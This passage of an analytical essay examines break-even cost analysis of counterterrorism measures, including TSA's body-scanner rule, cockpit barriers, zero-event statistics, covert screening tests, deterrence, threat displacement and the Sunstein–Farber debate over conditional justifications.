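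The release also supports Harper and colleagues' complaint about secrecy, though not quite in the way they expected. Because they could not see TSA's secret figures, they made the scanners look better than those figures did. They assumed that scanners would stop 85 to 90 percent of the bombers who would otherwise succeed, while TSA's analysts had estimated about half that at best in their cautious forecast. With TSA's percentages and the critics' cost and loss, the threshold would have been one otherwise-successful attack every four to ten years, instead of one every 18.

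The panel's decision shows that it was possible to separate the sensitive numbers from the rest, as Harper and colleagues had proposed. It doesn't prove that TSA could have safely released the same pages in 2013, because the information that would help an attacker changes as the machines change.

The secret analysis included something close to a break-even chart, which plotted the damage that scanners would prevent against their 13-year cost for different numbers of attempted attacks, up to 13. The analysts concluded that the potential damage prevented was significant compared with the cost. But such a chart can't show whether the scanners are worthwhile without an estimate of how many attempts to expect, and the analysts treated the level of threat as fixed.

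### Did TSA argue that the scanners met the threshold?

TSA never said how many attacks it thought the scanners would avert. It gave the thresholds, described the threat and concluded that the scanners were justified, leaving readers to compare the threat with the thresholds themselves.

TSA listed four plots involving non-metallic explosives: the shoe bomber of 2001, the underwear bomber of 2009, bombs hidden in printer cartridges in 2010, and a second underwear bomb that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen developed in 2012. TSA's scanners at American airports could not have stopped any of them. The shoe bomber and the underwear bomber boarded abroad, where TSA doesn't run the checkpoints, the printer cartridges travelled as cargo, and nobody carried the 2012 bomb onto an aircraft. The plots show that terrorists wanted to use such bombs, but four plots in 11 years is not an attack rate that can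 be compared with the threshold of one every five years.

One commenter made the opposite mistake, arguing that scanners could not be worth their cost because they would have prevented only two bombings in the previous 12 years. Preventing two airliner bombings in 12 years would have met TSA's threshold for every aircraft in its table except the smallest.

TSA also relied on deterrence. It quoted researchers who had written that a radiation detector at a port could be cost-effective without ever finding a weapon, if it discouraged smugglers from trying. That is true, and it is a reason to count deterred attacks among those averted, but it doesn't lower the number required. TSA would still have had to argue that deterrence and detection together averted at least one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years.

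TSA's weakest argument was that the lack of successful attacks supported the scanners. It was replying to commenters who had pointed out that no bomber had succeeded on a flight from an American airport since September 11, including in the years before the scanners. Because the record was the same before and after the scanners were introduced, it gives little support to either side.

### Who checked the answer?

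GAO must report to Congress on every major rule. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016) repeated the break-even result and confirmed that TSA had followed the required procedures. GAO did not assess whether the scanners were likely to avert enough attacks to break even, because its review covers only the procedures. OMB also reviewed the rule.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and other opponents then challenged the rule in court. They argued that TSA had paid too little attention to privacy and to people who would drive instead of flying, and had not shown that scanners were the best way to screen passengers. In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge in a short unpublished memorandum, *Competitive Enterprise Institute, et al., v. DHS*. The judges found TSA's answers adequate and deferred to its judgment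 on national security, without mentioning the break-even analysis.

TSA therefore won without having to show that the scanners met the threshold. A stricter court would have had to deal with scanners that had already been in general use for six years when the rule took effect. Even a clear failure of the test would not have shown what to use instead, because TSA had rejected the alternatives, such as more pat-downs or swabbing passengers for traces of explosive, without calculating a threshold for any of them.

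### Comparing one rule with another

Break-even analysis was already used in homeland security before 2016. Stewart and Mueller wrote in 2011 that analysts were using it more and more, and cited a 2009 article by Scott Farrow and Stuart Shapiro on its difficulties. Several rules have been tested this way, but ranking them by their thresholds could be misleading.

The FAA's rule on cockpit barriers shows how comparing published break-even thresholds can go wrong. The FAA's published threshold for barriers was one averted attack every 151 years, while TSA's most favourable figure for scanners was one every 23.5 years, which makes the barriers look about six times better. Correcting the FAA's arithmetic changes its threshold to one every 1,760 years and makes the barriers look 75 times better.

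Part of this larger gap comes from the losses the two agencies chose. TSA counted only the aircraft and the people on board, for a loss of at most $4.81 billion per attack. The FAA used a loss of $35.7 billion, more than seven times as high. If the FAA had counted losses as TSA did, its barriers would have needed to avert one hijacking every 53 to 237 years. If TSA had used the FAA's figure, its scanners would have needed to avert one bombing every 175 years. For any given loss, the scanners have to avert about ten times as many attacks as the barriers because they cost about ten times as much.

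Some difference in the losses is reasonable, because a hijacker can steer an airliner into a city and a bomber usually can't. But people may stop flying after either kind of attack, and TSA left that cost out. The rule on travel documents at land borders used another measure, the damage that businesses insure. Officials should put the losses on the same basis before comparing the rules' thresholds.

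## How can anyone judge whether a threshold has been met?

An analyst judges whether a break-even threshold has been met by comparing it with a plausible range for the unknown quantity. A measure passes if the whole range lies above the threshold and fails if the whole range lies below it. If the threshold falls inside the range, the analyst needs better evidence. That evidence can come from the number of years without an attack, computer models of terrorism, tests of the measure, or experts' opinions.

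### What quiet years can rule out

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret a run of years in which nothing happened. If no event has occurred in n years, the 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can be 95 percent confident only that the risk of death is below about 10 percent.

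The rule follows from treating attacks as random events with a steady rate λ, so that the chance of none in n years is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3, so at any rate above about 3/n, n years without an attack would be less than 5 percent likely.

American airlines have had roughly 24 years without a successful hijacking. The upper bound on the annual rate is therefore 3/24, or 12.5 percent, equivalent to one hijacking every eight years. This counts against measures that need a high attack rate to break even. But it would take about 600 years without one to rule out a rate of 0.5 percent a year, Stewart and Mueller's threshold for secondary cockpit barriers.

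The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Suppose that, to be safe, officials assume a hijacking rate of 12.5 percent a year. At $50 billion per hijacking, the expected loss is $6.25 billion a year, which would justify almost any cockpit measure. After only three years without a hijacking, the bound would have been one hijacking a year and the expected loss $50 billion. Officials who reason this way will spend most on the threats they have watched for the shortest time. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95 percent bounds to be conservative can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They think it is better to be candid and use all the available information.

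*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several bounds together compounds their pessimism. Suppose there are five kinds of attack and none has happened in 24 years. The bounds for the five kinds add up to 62.5 percent a year, but the same 24 years give a bound of only 12.5 percent a year when all five are counted together.

Winkler and colleagues favour a Bayesian alternative. The analyst starts with a judgment about how likely each possible rate is, then revises it using the record. An analyst who starts by treating every rate as equally likely will, after 24 years without an attack, have an average estimate of one attack every 24 years. Another standard way of expressing ignorance gives one every 48 years, so analysts who claim to know nothing can disagree by a factor of two. Real information, where it exists, is a better starting point. If an analyst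 already expects one attack every 50 years, and gives that judgment as much weight as 50 years of records, 24 years without an attack lower the estimate to one every 74 years.

### Was it quiet because of the security?

A more serious problem is that the quiet years happened with security in place, while the threshold concerns attacks that would succeed without it. If security stops a share r of attacks, n quiet years are compatible with up to (3/n) / (1 − r) attacks a year without it. Mueller and Stewart assumed that all American security measures, together with a watchful public, reduce the risk by 95 percent. On that assumption, an upper limit of 12.5 percent a year with security implies up to 2.5 attacks a year without it (0.125 / 0.05).

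| Share of attacks that security stops | Highest attack rate without security that 24 quiet years allow |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 every 8 years |
| 50% | 1 every 4 years |
| 90% | 1.25 a year |
| 95% | 2.5 a year |
| 99% | 12.5 a year |

The more effective people believe the security is, the more attacks they can believe it is preventing without contradicting the record. If they think it is perfect, they can believe it is preventing any number of attacks.

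This weakens part of the case against the $75 billion increase in American counterterrorism spending. The increase breaks even on attacks the size of September 11 if 0.75 a year would succeed without any security. If security stops 95 percent of them, about one will succeed every 27 years, and there is a 41 percent chance that none will succeed in 24 years. The spending could therefore still be worthwhile even though there has not been another September 11. At the break-even rate for Boston-size attacks, 15 would succeed every year despite the security. Nothing like that has happened, so attacks of that size alone cannot justify the spending.

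Failed attacks can narrow the range further. If security were stopping more than two attacks a year, at least some of them should have led to arrests or the discovery of weapons or unexploded bombs. Mueller and Stewart's count of known plots is therefore more informative than the number of years without an attack.

Officials sometimes infer that a security measure works because no attack has occurred. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that air marshal officials cited the absence of any hijacking of an American airliner since 2002 as evidence that marshals deter attacks, but had no specific evidence that marshals had contributed to that absence.

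### A model built for insurers

Insurers can't wait for a long record before setting prices, so they use models like the one behind LaTourrette and Willis's study of the border rule, published in 2008. Risk Management Solutions built the model and also sponsored the RAND centre that produced the study.

The model starts with the chances that terrorists will attack the United States in the next year, succeed, and attack several places at once. It divides this risk among cities, 35 types of target and 37 methods of attack, ranging from a 600-pound bomb to genetically engineered smallpox. If there is an attack, the model gives an 89 percent chance that it will be in one of ten cities. It assigns lower probabilities to methods that need more money, skill and time. Engineering models of blasts, fires and toxic clouds then estimate the damage to people and buildings.

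The model's standard estimate of annual losses was 450 deaths, more than 8,000 injuries and $1.3 billion of damage to property and business. LaTourrette and Willis valued each death at $3 million or $6 million and the injuries in different ways, which gave an expected loss of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The border rule would cost about $360 million a year, so it would have to reduce that loss by 7 to 13 percent to break even.

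They then halved and doubled the risk. The table shows how much of the expected loss the rule would have to remove in some of their cases.

| How deaths and injuries are valued | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Twice the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| What people pay to avoid risk, $3 million per death | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| Lost quality of life, $6 million per death | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

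LaTourrette and Willis considered the values in the top row much too low because those values leave out pain and suffering. Without that row, the required reduction ranges from 3.5 to 26 percent.

But they chose to halve and double the risk because the true uncertainty was hard to work out. If the standard estimate were ten times too high, the expected loss would be $270 million to $520 million, and the rule would have to remove between 69 and 133 percent of it. At the upper end of that range, even a rule that ended terrorism in the United States would not be worth its cost.

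The later record is only a weak check on the model. September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people, so 450 deaths a year is equivalent to one such attack every six or seven years. The United States had no such attack between 2005 and 2014, the ten years that LaTourrette and Willis considered, and terrorists killed far fewer people there than the 4,500 expected. But even if the model were right, and all the expected deaths came from attacks that large, there would have been about a 22 percent chance of ten years without one. The model also leaves out some losses, including harm to customers and passers-by, government buildings and staff, and the wider economy, so an analyst who thinks it exaggerates the number of attacks could still believe its total is about right.

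LaTourrette and Willis did not estimate how much the border rule would reduce the risk, and the model cannot be used to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the expected loss comes from attackers who would cross a land border without proper documents. To reduce the total by 10 percent, the rule would have to stop half of them, and those it stopped must not find another way in. LaTourrette and Willis described three ways to estimate such effects: evaluating programmes in operation, modelling them and asking experts. They wrote that only the first can provide empirical evidence that risk has fallen.

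### Sending in fake bombs

Airport checkpoints are among the few security measures that officials can test directly. Undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security pose as passengers and try to carry mock explosives or banned weapons past the screeners. The investigators succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). One investigator set off an alarm, and the officer who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

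The department ran more tests in 2017. Asked by ABC News whether the failure rate was 80 percent, a source said that was "in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). CBS News put the rate at more than 70 percent, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles (2017, *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds*). The official results are classified, but GAO (2019) confirmed that the tests found deficiencies in screeners' performance.

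The first result, three detections in 70 attempts, is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1 to 12 percent. The difficulty of the tests matters more than this imprecision. John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told Congress in 2013 that the testers were like "super terrorists", who know the screening procedures exactly and can hide things better than any real terrorist could. If he was right, the checkpoints would catch a larger share of real attackers than of testers.

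Easier tests can instead make screening look better than it is. TSA also had its own local staff test the checkpoints, and in 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports. GAO found that screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests, so the local results had probably been too high. That same year, nearly 95 percent of screeners passed every part of their annual skills test on the first attempt.

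A detection rate, even if measured perfectly, is not the same as the risk reduction r in the break-even formula, partly because r depends on what would happen without the measure. Suppose metal detectors alone would find 10 percent of weapons, and adding a new scanner raises this to 28 percent. The share of weapons that gets through falls from 90 to 72 percent, so the scanner's r is 20 percent. Also, because r is a share of the loss, a checkpoint that finds most knives but few bombs could have a high detection rate and a low r.

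Deterrence can matter even more. The railway in the earlier example spends $100 million a year on bag checks, and each bombing would cost $2 billion. Suppose its staff find only 5 percent of the dummy bombs that testers send through. If r is also 5 percent, the checks break even only if bombers would otherwise succeed at least once a year. Now suppose the checks also persuade one bomber in five to give up. Then 80 percent still try and 95 percent of those get through, so 76 percent of planned attacks succeed and r is 24 percent. The threshold falls to about one otherwise-successful attack every five years.

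### What the auditors found

GAO examined six of TSA's measures in its 2017 audit and found that TSA had data on how well four of them detected or stopped threats. Some of the data were of little use for a break-even analysis. TSA reported checking all 816 million passenger records against its watch lists in 2015, but it could not measure how often the system missed someone on a list. The test results for sniffer dogs contained duplicate entries and errors, and some results may never have been recorded.

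TSA had no data on the effectiveness of its air marshals, who cost about $800 million in 2015, or of the officers it trained to spot suspicious behaviour. Those officers looked for signs of stress, fear or deception, and TSA cited 178 sources to support its choice of signs. GAO concluded that 175 of the sources provided no valid evidence for the signs TSA had cited them to support.

TSA had not measured deterrence for any of the six. Its officials correctly told GAO that deterrence was hard to measure, but a research centre funded by the department thought it was possible to learn something about it by letting covert testers choose their own method of attack and seeing which security measures they avoided. An official in charge of planning thought such research could also show the point at which adding marshals would deter few more attackers.

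TSA later took up the idea. From 2018 to 2021 it studied how attackers might change their plans in response to checkpoints, baggage checks and marshals, and the department studied whether it could measure the deterrent effect of sniffer dogs. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, noting that officials had used the findings to make decisions about security measures. GAO did not report an estimate of how many attacks any measure deters, which is necessary for a break-even analysis.

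### How far do experts disagree?

When nobody has measured a quantity, analysts usually ask experts. Risk Management Solutions gets its attack probabilities from experts, so its model organises their opinions rather than providing separate evidence. TSA also asked experts when it built a tool for comparing security measures and had no data on its behaviour officers.

Researchers have developed formal methods for this, called expert elicitation, in which they ask several experts structured questions, try to correct for common biases and combine the answers into probabilities. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted that expert judgment is often the best option available when officials have to respond quickly to a threat. It also noted that the department had little guidance on when or how to use formal elicitation.

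Experts can disagree widely about how likely rare attacks are. The table compares estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism from the 2000s with the cut in the yearly chance, 1.5 percentage points, that the $75 billion needs to break even. It treats each estimate as the chance of an explosion in New York, although Garwin's and the poll's covered wider areas. The last column shows the chance of no explosion from the date of the estimate to 2026 if the yearly chance had stayed the same.

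| Estimate | Chance per year | Share of the risk the spending must remove | Chance of no explosion by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Garwin, 2007 | 20% | 7.5% | 1% |
| Graham Allison, 2004 | 6.6% | 23% | 22% |
| Poll of 85 experts, 2004–2005 (average) | 3.4% | 44% | 48% |

The highest estimate is about six times the lowest, and Mueller thought the chance was smaller than any of these estimates. LaTourrette and Willis's range, from half the standard risk to twice it, looks narrow by comparison.

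Years without an attack are more useful for judging the experts' forecasts than for measuring the effect of security. The experts were predicting what would happen with the existing security in place, so we can compare their forecasts directly with the record. Garwin's now looks much too high, unless the danger fell sharply soon after he made it. We can't tell from the record whether the poll's average or a much lower figure is more accurate.

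### The National Research Council's verdict

For a 2010 review requested by Congress, a National Research Council committee examined six of the Department of Homeland Security's risk models and processes. It approved of the general approach, which breaks risk down into the threat, the vulnerability of the target and the consequences of an attack. But it judged the department's methods for analyzing terrorism risk inadequate because nobody had tested whether they were valid or reliable.

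Most of the models were complicated and poorly documented, and some gave results that looked far more precise than they were. The department's analysts rarely mentioned uncertainty when they met the committee. Their model of biological terrorism needed more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Defense Department, had concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events that have never happened. It recommended working on smaller, testable parts of the problem.

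These criticisms are a good reason to prefer a break-even threshold to a precise estimate of net benefits. But they also make it harder to decide whether a measure meets the threshold, because an attack rate too unreliable for a full cost-benefit analysis is just as unreliable when compared with λ*. A very rough estimate was enough for the Justice Department's prison rule because its threshold was so low, but nobody can be that confident about a border rule that must reduce all terrorism losses by 7 to 13 percent to break even.

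The committee also warned against multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences as if they were independent. Terrorists look for valuable, weakly defended targets, so protecting one target changes the chance of an attack on the others. The break-even formula multiplies λ, r and L in much the same way. An analyst who estimates each separately, from past attacks and covert tests, may therefore get the wrong answer even if each estimate was accurate before the measure began.

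## What changes when attackers respond to the measure?

A railway that starts checking bags may change how many bombers it faces, but the simple break-even formula assumes that the checks do not affect the attack rate λ. Some bombers who learn of the checks may give up and never attack anything. This is deterrence, and counting only the bombs found leaves out its benefit. Others may bomb a bus queue instead, which is threat-shifting. The fall in station bombings then overstates what the checks achieve.

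The railway can't use its own records to tell the two responses apart, because fewer bombers come to its stations either way. Someone has to look at what happens to the buses, markets and other places that those bombers could have attacked.

### What a moved attack costs

Suppose a measure prevents attacks that would each have cost L, but a share d of them move to other targets, where each causes an average loss of L'. Then:

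benefit per prevented attack = L − dL'

The break-even attack rate becomes:

λ* = C / (r × (L − dL'))

Here r covers only losses at the protected target. LaTourrette and Willis defined r to include losses elsewhere, so an analyst who used their r in this formula would subtract the losses from displaced attacks twice.

The bag checks cost $100 million a year and remove 25 percent of the expected loss from station bombings, which cost $2 billion each. If bombers would succeed once every four years without the checks, the checks prevent the equivalent of one bombing every 16 years.

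| What the prevented bombers do | Benefit per prevented attack | Benefit per year | Attack rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | $2 billion | $125 million | 1 every 5 years |
| Half move to targets where an attack costs $2 billion | $1 billion | $63 million | 1 every 2.5 years |
| Half move to targets where an attack costs $200 million | $1.9 billion | $119 million | 1 every 4.75 years |
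| A quarter move to targets where an attack costs $10 billion | −$500 million | −$31 million | None |

The checks pass if all the bombers give up, and fail if half of them move to targets where a bombing would cause equal losses. If bombings at the new targets would cause much smaller losses, the checks pass even if every bomber moves. In the last row, each prevented bombing leads to larger losses elsewhere, so the checks would do harm even if they were free.

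An analyst who can't estimate d can calculate the most displacement at which the checks still break even. At one attack every four years, that limit is reached when dL' is $400 million. This happens if one bomber in five moves to an equally costly target, or if all of them move to targets where an attack costs $400 million.

Attackers can also wait. If a bomber postpones for ten years an attack that would do $2 billion in damage, the present value of that damage, discounted at 3 percent a year, is about $1.5 billion. The delay is therefore worth about $500 million, and more if the police catch him in the meantime.

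Besides moving or waiting, attackers may hide from a defence, attack it directly or put up with its effects, according to Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues (2018) in *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*. If bombers learn to hide bombs from the railway's staff, r falls over time. If it fell steadily from 25 percent to zero over ten years, it would average 12.5 percent and the threshold would double.

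Adapting also takes effort and resources. *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts Deployed Against a Dynamic Terrorist Threat* (Jackson, 2007) counts this burden on attackers among the benefits of security. A group that has to find a new target and learn a new method may fail, so L' should be the average loss from all the moved attacks, including those that fail.

### Metal detectors and hijackers

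The best-known evidence of threat-shifting comes from the metal detectors that American airports began using on all passengers in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how the number of each kind of attack changed after governments introduced new policies, allowing for the effect of each kind on the others. Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Similarly, after American embassies strengthened their defences, attacks on the buildings fell but assassinations of officials outside them rose.

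These results are good evidence that d is above zero, but a break-even analysis also needs the losses from each type of attack. If detectors prevented ten hijackings and four kidnappings took their place, d would be 40 percent, yet the detectors could still have prevented most of the harm. The detectors' effect is also somewhat uncertain because the United States and Cuba agreed to act against hijackers around the same time, in February 1973.

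The substitution may be weaker today. Many hijackers of the 1970s wanted hostages to bargain with, and a kidnapping could serve the same purpose. Someone who wants to crash an airliner into a city has no close substitute.

Evidence from Israel shows how hard it can be to estimate L'. *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland* (Mueller, 2010) describes suicide bombers who found shopping malls well guarded and blew themselves up in the street instead. Israeli officials counted this as a gain because they believed fewer people died. Mueller doubts that street attacks generally kill fewer people, since shoppers are often spread out inside a mall and packed more closely on the pavement outside.

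### What TSA left out of its model

In an appendix to their secret 2011 analysis of body scanners, TSA's analysts warned that attackers might delay an attack, choose another target, commit more resources or change weapons. Once every checkpoint had a scanner, a terrorist who had planned to hide a bomb under his clothes might instead fire a rocket-propelled grenade at the airport from its perimeter. The analysts noted that such an attack could do great damage. They suggested developing technologies that work against several kinds of attack, because nobody could predict which one terrorists would choose.

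Their estimates treated the level of threat as constant and left out deterrence and threat-shifting, because both were extremely difficult to quantify. Leaving out deterrence understates the scanners' benefit and leaving out threat-shifting overstates it, so the net error could go either way. If half the prevented bombers found another way to do equal damage, TSA's break-even threshold for the smallest aircraft would rise from one prevented bombing every 5.25 years to one every 2.6 years.

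The model allowed attackers to choose between checkpoint lanes, and the analysts assumed that capable attackers would always find the lanes with the weakest screening. The analysts' most cautious plan left 150 lanes without scanners, either because the machines wouldn't fit or because too few passengers used the lanes. Every capable attacker would have gone to those lanes, so the analysts added pat-downs there.

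Without the pat-downs, the scanners in all the other lanes would have done almost nothing against capable attackers. The benefit of a partial programme can therefore be much smaller than its coverage suggests. If scanners cover 90 percent of passengers, they screen about 90 percent of attackers who choose lanes at random, but none of those who know which lanes have no scanner and use them.

### A detector that never finds anything

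A measure that never catches anyone can still be worthwhile if it deters attacks. TSA made this point in its scanner rule using the example of port radiation detectors from *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson 2009).

Suppose port detectors for smuggled nuclear bombs cost $1 billion a year and a nuclear explosion at a major port would cost $1 trillion, the figure Mueller and Stewart used. The detectors break even if they prevent one explosion every 1,000 years, whether by finding bombs or by deterring smugglers. But if half the smugglers would instead bring the bomb ashore from a small boat and do as much damage, the detectors have to prevent one port explosion every 500 years to break even.

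But detectors that deter nobody, because nobody was planning to smuggle a bomb, will also find nothing. To tell deterrence from the absence of a threat, an analyst needs evidence about smugglers, which is scarce. Thompson (2021), in *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, compared models of deterrence with records of smuggling and reached only tentative conclusions about when scanners might deter it. This was because there were few known cases of people smuggling nuclear or radioactive material across borders, the data on drug smuggling were too broad, and nobody had checked that the models of human behaviour applied to smugglers.

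Morral and Jackson also recognise that deterrence can transfer risk to other targets, including some that the defender values highly. Mueller thinks most attempts to protect particular places fail for this reason. The United States has about five million commercial buildings, and terrorists who want to kill people can find crowds almost anywhere. His example is a programme to protect about 200 of the country's most important bridges. A terrorist who gave up on those could attack one of 590,000 highway overpasses, and destroying a junction where several overpasses meet might do more damage than destroying a protected bridge.

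The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended an earlier version of Mueller's paper in *Homeland Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2008), and readers of his blog argued about it. One objected that, by the same reasoning, people shouldn't lock their front doors. Another answered that a homeowner gains when a burglar goes next door instead, but the government is responsible for both houses. This explains why a measure can pass a break-even test for the owner of a building and fail one for the country.

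Mueller makes two claims that affect the formula differently. The first is that any particular target is very unlikely to be attacked. If terrorists bombed one commercial building a year, chosen at random, and each bombing cost $2 billion, the expected loss per building would be only $400 a year. A guard would fail the break-even test even if attackers never switched targets. The second claim is that attackers can easily switch targets, which matters most where an attack is likely enough for protection to seem worthwhile.

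The two claims also fit different kinds of terrorist. Mueller describes most homegrown plotters as incompetent people who choose whatever is nearby, such as the man who planned to attack his local mall in Rockford, Illinois. Someone like that might give up if he found the mall guarded, or might go to another one. Mueller shows that there are plenty of other targets, but not how often such people go on to attack them, so an unlimited supply of targets doesn't mean that d is 100 percent.

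*The positive force of deterrence* presents a more favourable view of displacement. It uses game theory to estimate what happens when attackers avoid protected targets, and finds that this can multiply a measure's effect by ten or more, even if the measure isn't very good at stopping the attacks it faces. But that is the effect at one target, and the country as a whole benefits only if security steers attackers towards targets where they do less harm. *Cognitive Defense* traces this approach to Morral and Jackson, among others.

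### Travellers who drove instead

A measure can also cause harm without any response from attackers. Longer queues and higher costs at airports lead some passengers to make short trips by car, which is much more dangerous than flying. Mueller cites research by Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, among others, for an estimate that the extra screening introduced after September 11 caused 400 or more additional road deaths a year.

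If H is the yearly value of this harm, the analyst adds it to the cost:

λ* = (C + H) / (r × (L − dL'))

At $10 million per death, 400 deaths a year cost $4 billion. Stewart and Mueller used a loss of $26 billion for an airliner bombing. At that figure, the screening would have to prevent one attack every six and a half years to offset these deaths, even if it had no other costs. Counting only lives, it would have to save almost three airliners a year, each carrying about 150 people.

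As TSA's defence of its scanners implied, this objection applies to the whole increase in screening rather than to any one part of it. The estimate is also hard to make because both the new queues and fear of another hijacking gave people reasons to drive after the attacks.

Deaths caused by fear after an attack are part of the loss from that attack, so an analyst should include them in L. Mueller cites studies which concluded that more than 1,000 people died on the roads between September 11 and the end of 2001 because they were afraid to fly. Including these deaths adds about $10 billion to the value of preventing another September 11. Counting them as a cost of airport security would make a worthwhile measure look worse because of a harm it could help prevent.

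Security measures can also increase fear. Mueller describes a preliminary study in which guards, high walls and barbed wire made people feel safer from crime, but made them tense and suspicious when the purpose was to stop terrorists. This fear is another possible cost, and few analysts have tried to put a monetary value on it.

### Which measures are hardest to avoid?

Displacement reduces a measure's benefit least when the measure protects a whole class of targets and an attack on that class would be unusually damaging. Mueller's clearest example of protecting a whole class, taken from ordinary crime, is the American bus companies that required exact fares and put the money in locked boxes. Robbers could no longer find a bus with cash that was easy to steal.

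Cockpit barriers could have the same advantage. Suppose every hijacker stopped by the barriers bombed a train instead, at a cost of $5 billion. Preventing a $50 billion hijacking would still be worth $45 billion, so the barriers would have to avert one hijacking every 3,300 years rather than every 3,700. A guard at one of many similar office buildings doesn't have this advantage, because an attack on the building next door would cost about as much.

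However, until the whole American fleet has barriers, hijackers who can tell which aircraft lack them can choose one of those. The earlier thresholds are based on hijackers choosing at random, so the number of attacks needed for the barriers to break even may be higher. Hijackers' ability to choose unprotected aircraft also strengthens the case for fitting barriers to older aircraft.

Attackers also find it hard to avoid measures they cannot see or predict. A diagram in TSA's appendix shows features that may affect attackers' behaviour, including whether a measure is open or hidden, and random or fixed. Air marshals are hard to avoid for this reason, though their cost is still a problem.

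Police work, intelligence and border controls are less affected when attackers switch targets, since they make an attack harder whatever the target. But a group may replace a plotter who goes to prison, and border controls may lead foreign terrorists to attack another country instead. Whether to subtract the losses from attacks abroad depends on whether the government counts harm to people there.

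Measures that limit damage vary more in how much value they lose when attackers switch targets. Mueller points out that chemical sensors in Manhattan would achieve little if terrorists knew about them and attacked Newark instead. He is more favourable to backup systems for parts of the power network whose failure would black out a large area. Attackers might still choose another target, but the backups would also maintain power after lightning, high winds or an employee's mistake, which don't shift to other targets in response to protection.

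## Is passing a break-even test a good reason to adopt a measure?

If officials correctly judge that a measure's benefits reach the break-even threshold, adopting it is better than doing nothing. That is only part of the case for adopting it, because a smaller version might bring a larger net benefit, or a different measure might provide the same benefit at half the cost. The test can also mislead officials who wrongly believe they know enough to judge whether the benefits reach the threshold. In 2014, Sunstein defended break-even analysis as the best way to decide when benefits are hard to measure, and Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the case for it was unproven.

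### Sunstein's defence

Sunstein listed many rules that agencies had tested this way. One was a 2011 proposal to control sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in the bomb that destroyed the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The Department of Homeland Security put the cost of that attack at $1.35 billion, including 168 deaths, and the cost of the rule at $95.5 million a year. The rule would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14 years. This calculation does not show whether the rule is likely to do that, and Sunstein suggested three ways to judge the likelihood without simply guessing.

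The best approach is to find a lower or upper bound for the benefits. For security measures, upper bounds are usually easier to find, because years without an attack limit how high the attack rate can be. A lower bound is harder to defend unless the break-even threshold is very low, as it is for cockpit barriers. Officials can therefore rule out some expensive measures more confidently than they can approve moderately priced ones.

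When officials have no bounds on a benefit, they can compare it with things that agencies have already valued. The Environmental Protection Agency values avoiding a non-fatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000, and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. Sunstein imagines a $200 million rule that would slightly improve the water in 20 small lakes. The rule would be hard to defend because it would cost $10 million per lake, which is more than the value of a statistical life. If it improved 200,000 lakes and rivers, it would cost only $1,000 for each.

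Sunstein warns that dividing a cost into very small units can make almost anything look cheap. The Department of Justice calculated that one of its requirements for wheelchair access to toilets would break even if users valued the benefits at $2.20 a visit. For someone who makes two visits on each of 300 working days, that is $1,320 a year. In the same way, the $75 billion increase in American counterterrorism spending comes to only 67 cents a day for each American.

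If officials have neither bounds nor useful comparisons, Sunstein thinks they should still state the conditions under which the measure would be worthwhile, which he calls a conditional justification. Officials then have to say what they don't know, and other people can question their assumptions and check them later. TSA's analysis of its body scanners was a conditional justification.

Sunstein concedes that a conditional justification may not settle anything. An agency that goes ahead on that basis is choosing to be cautious, following a hunch or just announcing its conclusion, and he says this applies to rules against terrorism too. But he also argues that agencies need not wait for proof of a benefit before acting, since people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the odds of a fire.

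### Can officials set the bounds?

Farber (2014) points out in *Breaking Bad?* that agencies use break-even analysis only when they know too little to make a single estimate. He accepts that someone who can't say whether a risk is 15 percent may still know that it is between 10 and 20 percent. But he doubts that officials who know so little will usually get the range right. Members of a group tend to adopt one another's views, and years without a disaster encourage them to treat a small risk as zero. For example, officials failed to foresee that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings, or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown.

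Sunstein's article contains a partial answer. He accepts that some problems may be too uncertain for any form of break-even analysis, and says that officials should then admit what they don't know. He also conceded in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis is difficult or perhaps impossible when nobody can assign probabilities. His advice helps officials who recognise their ignorance, but not those who confidently set a wrong upper bound, which is the failure that worries Farber most.

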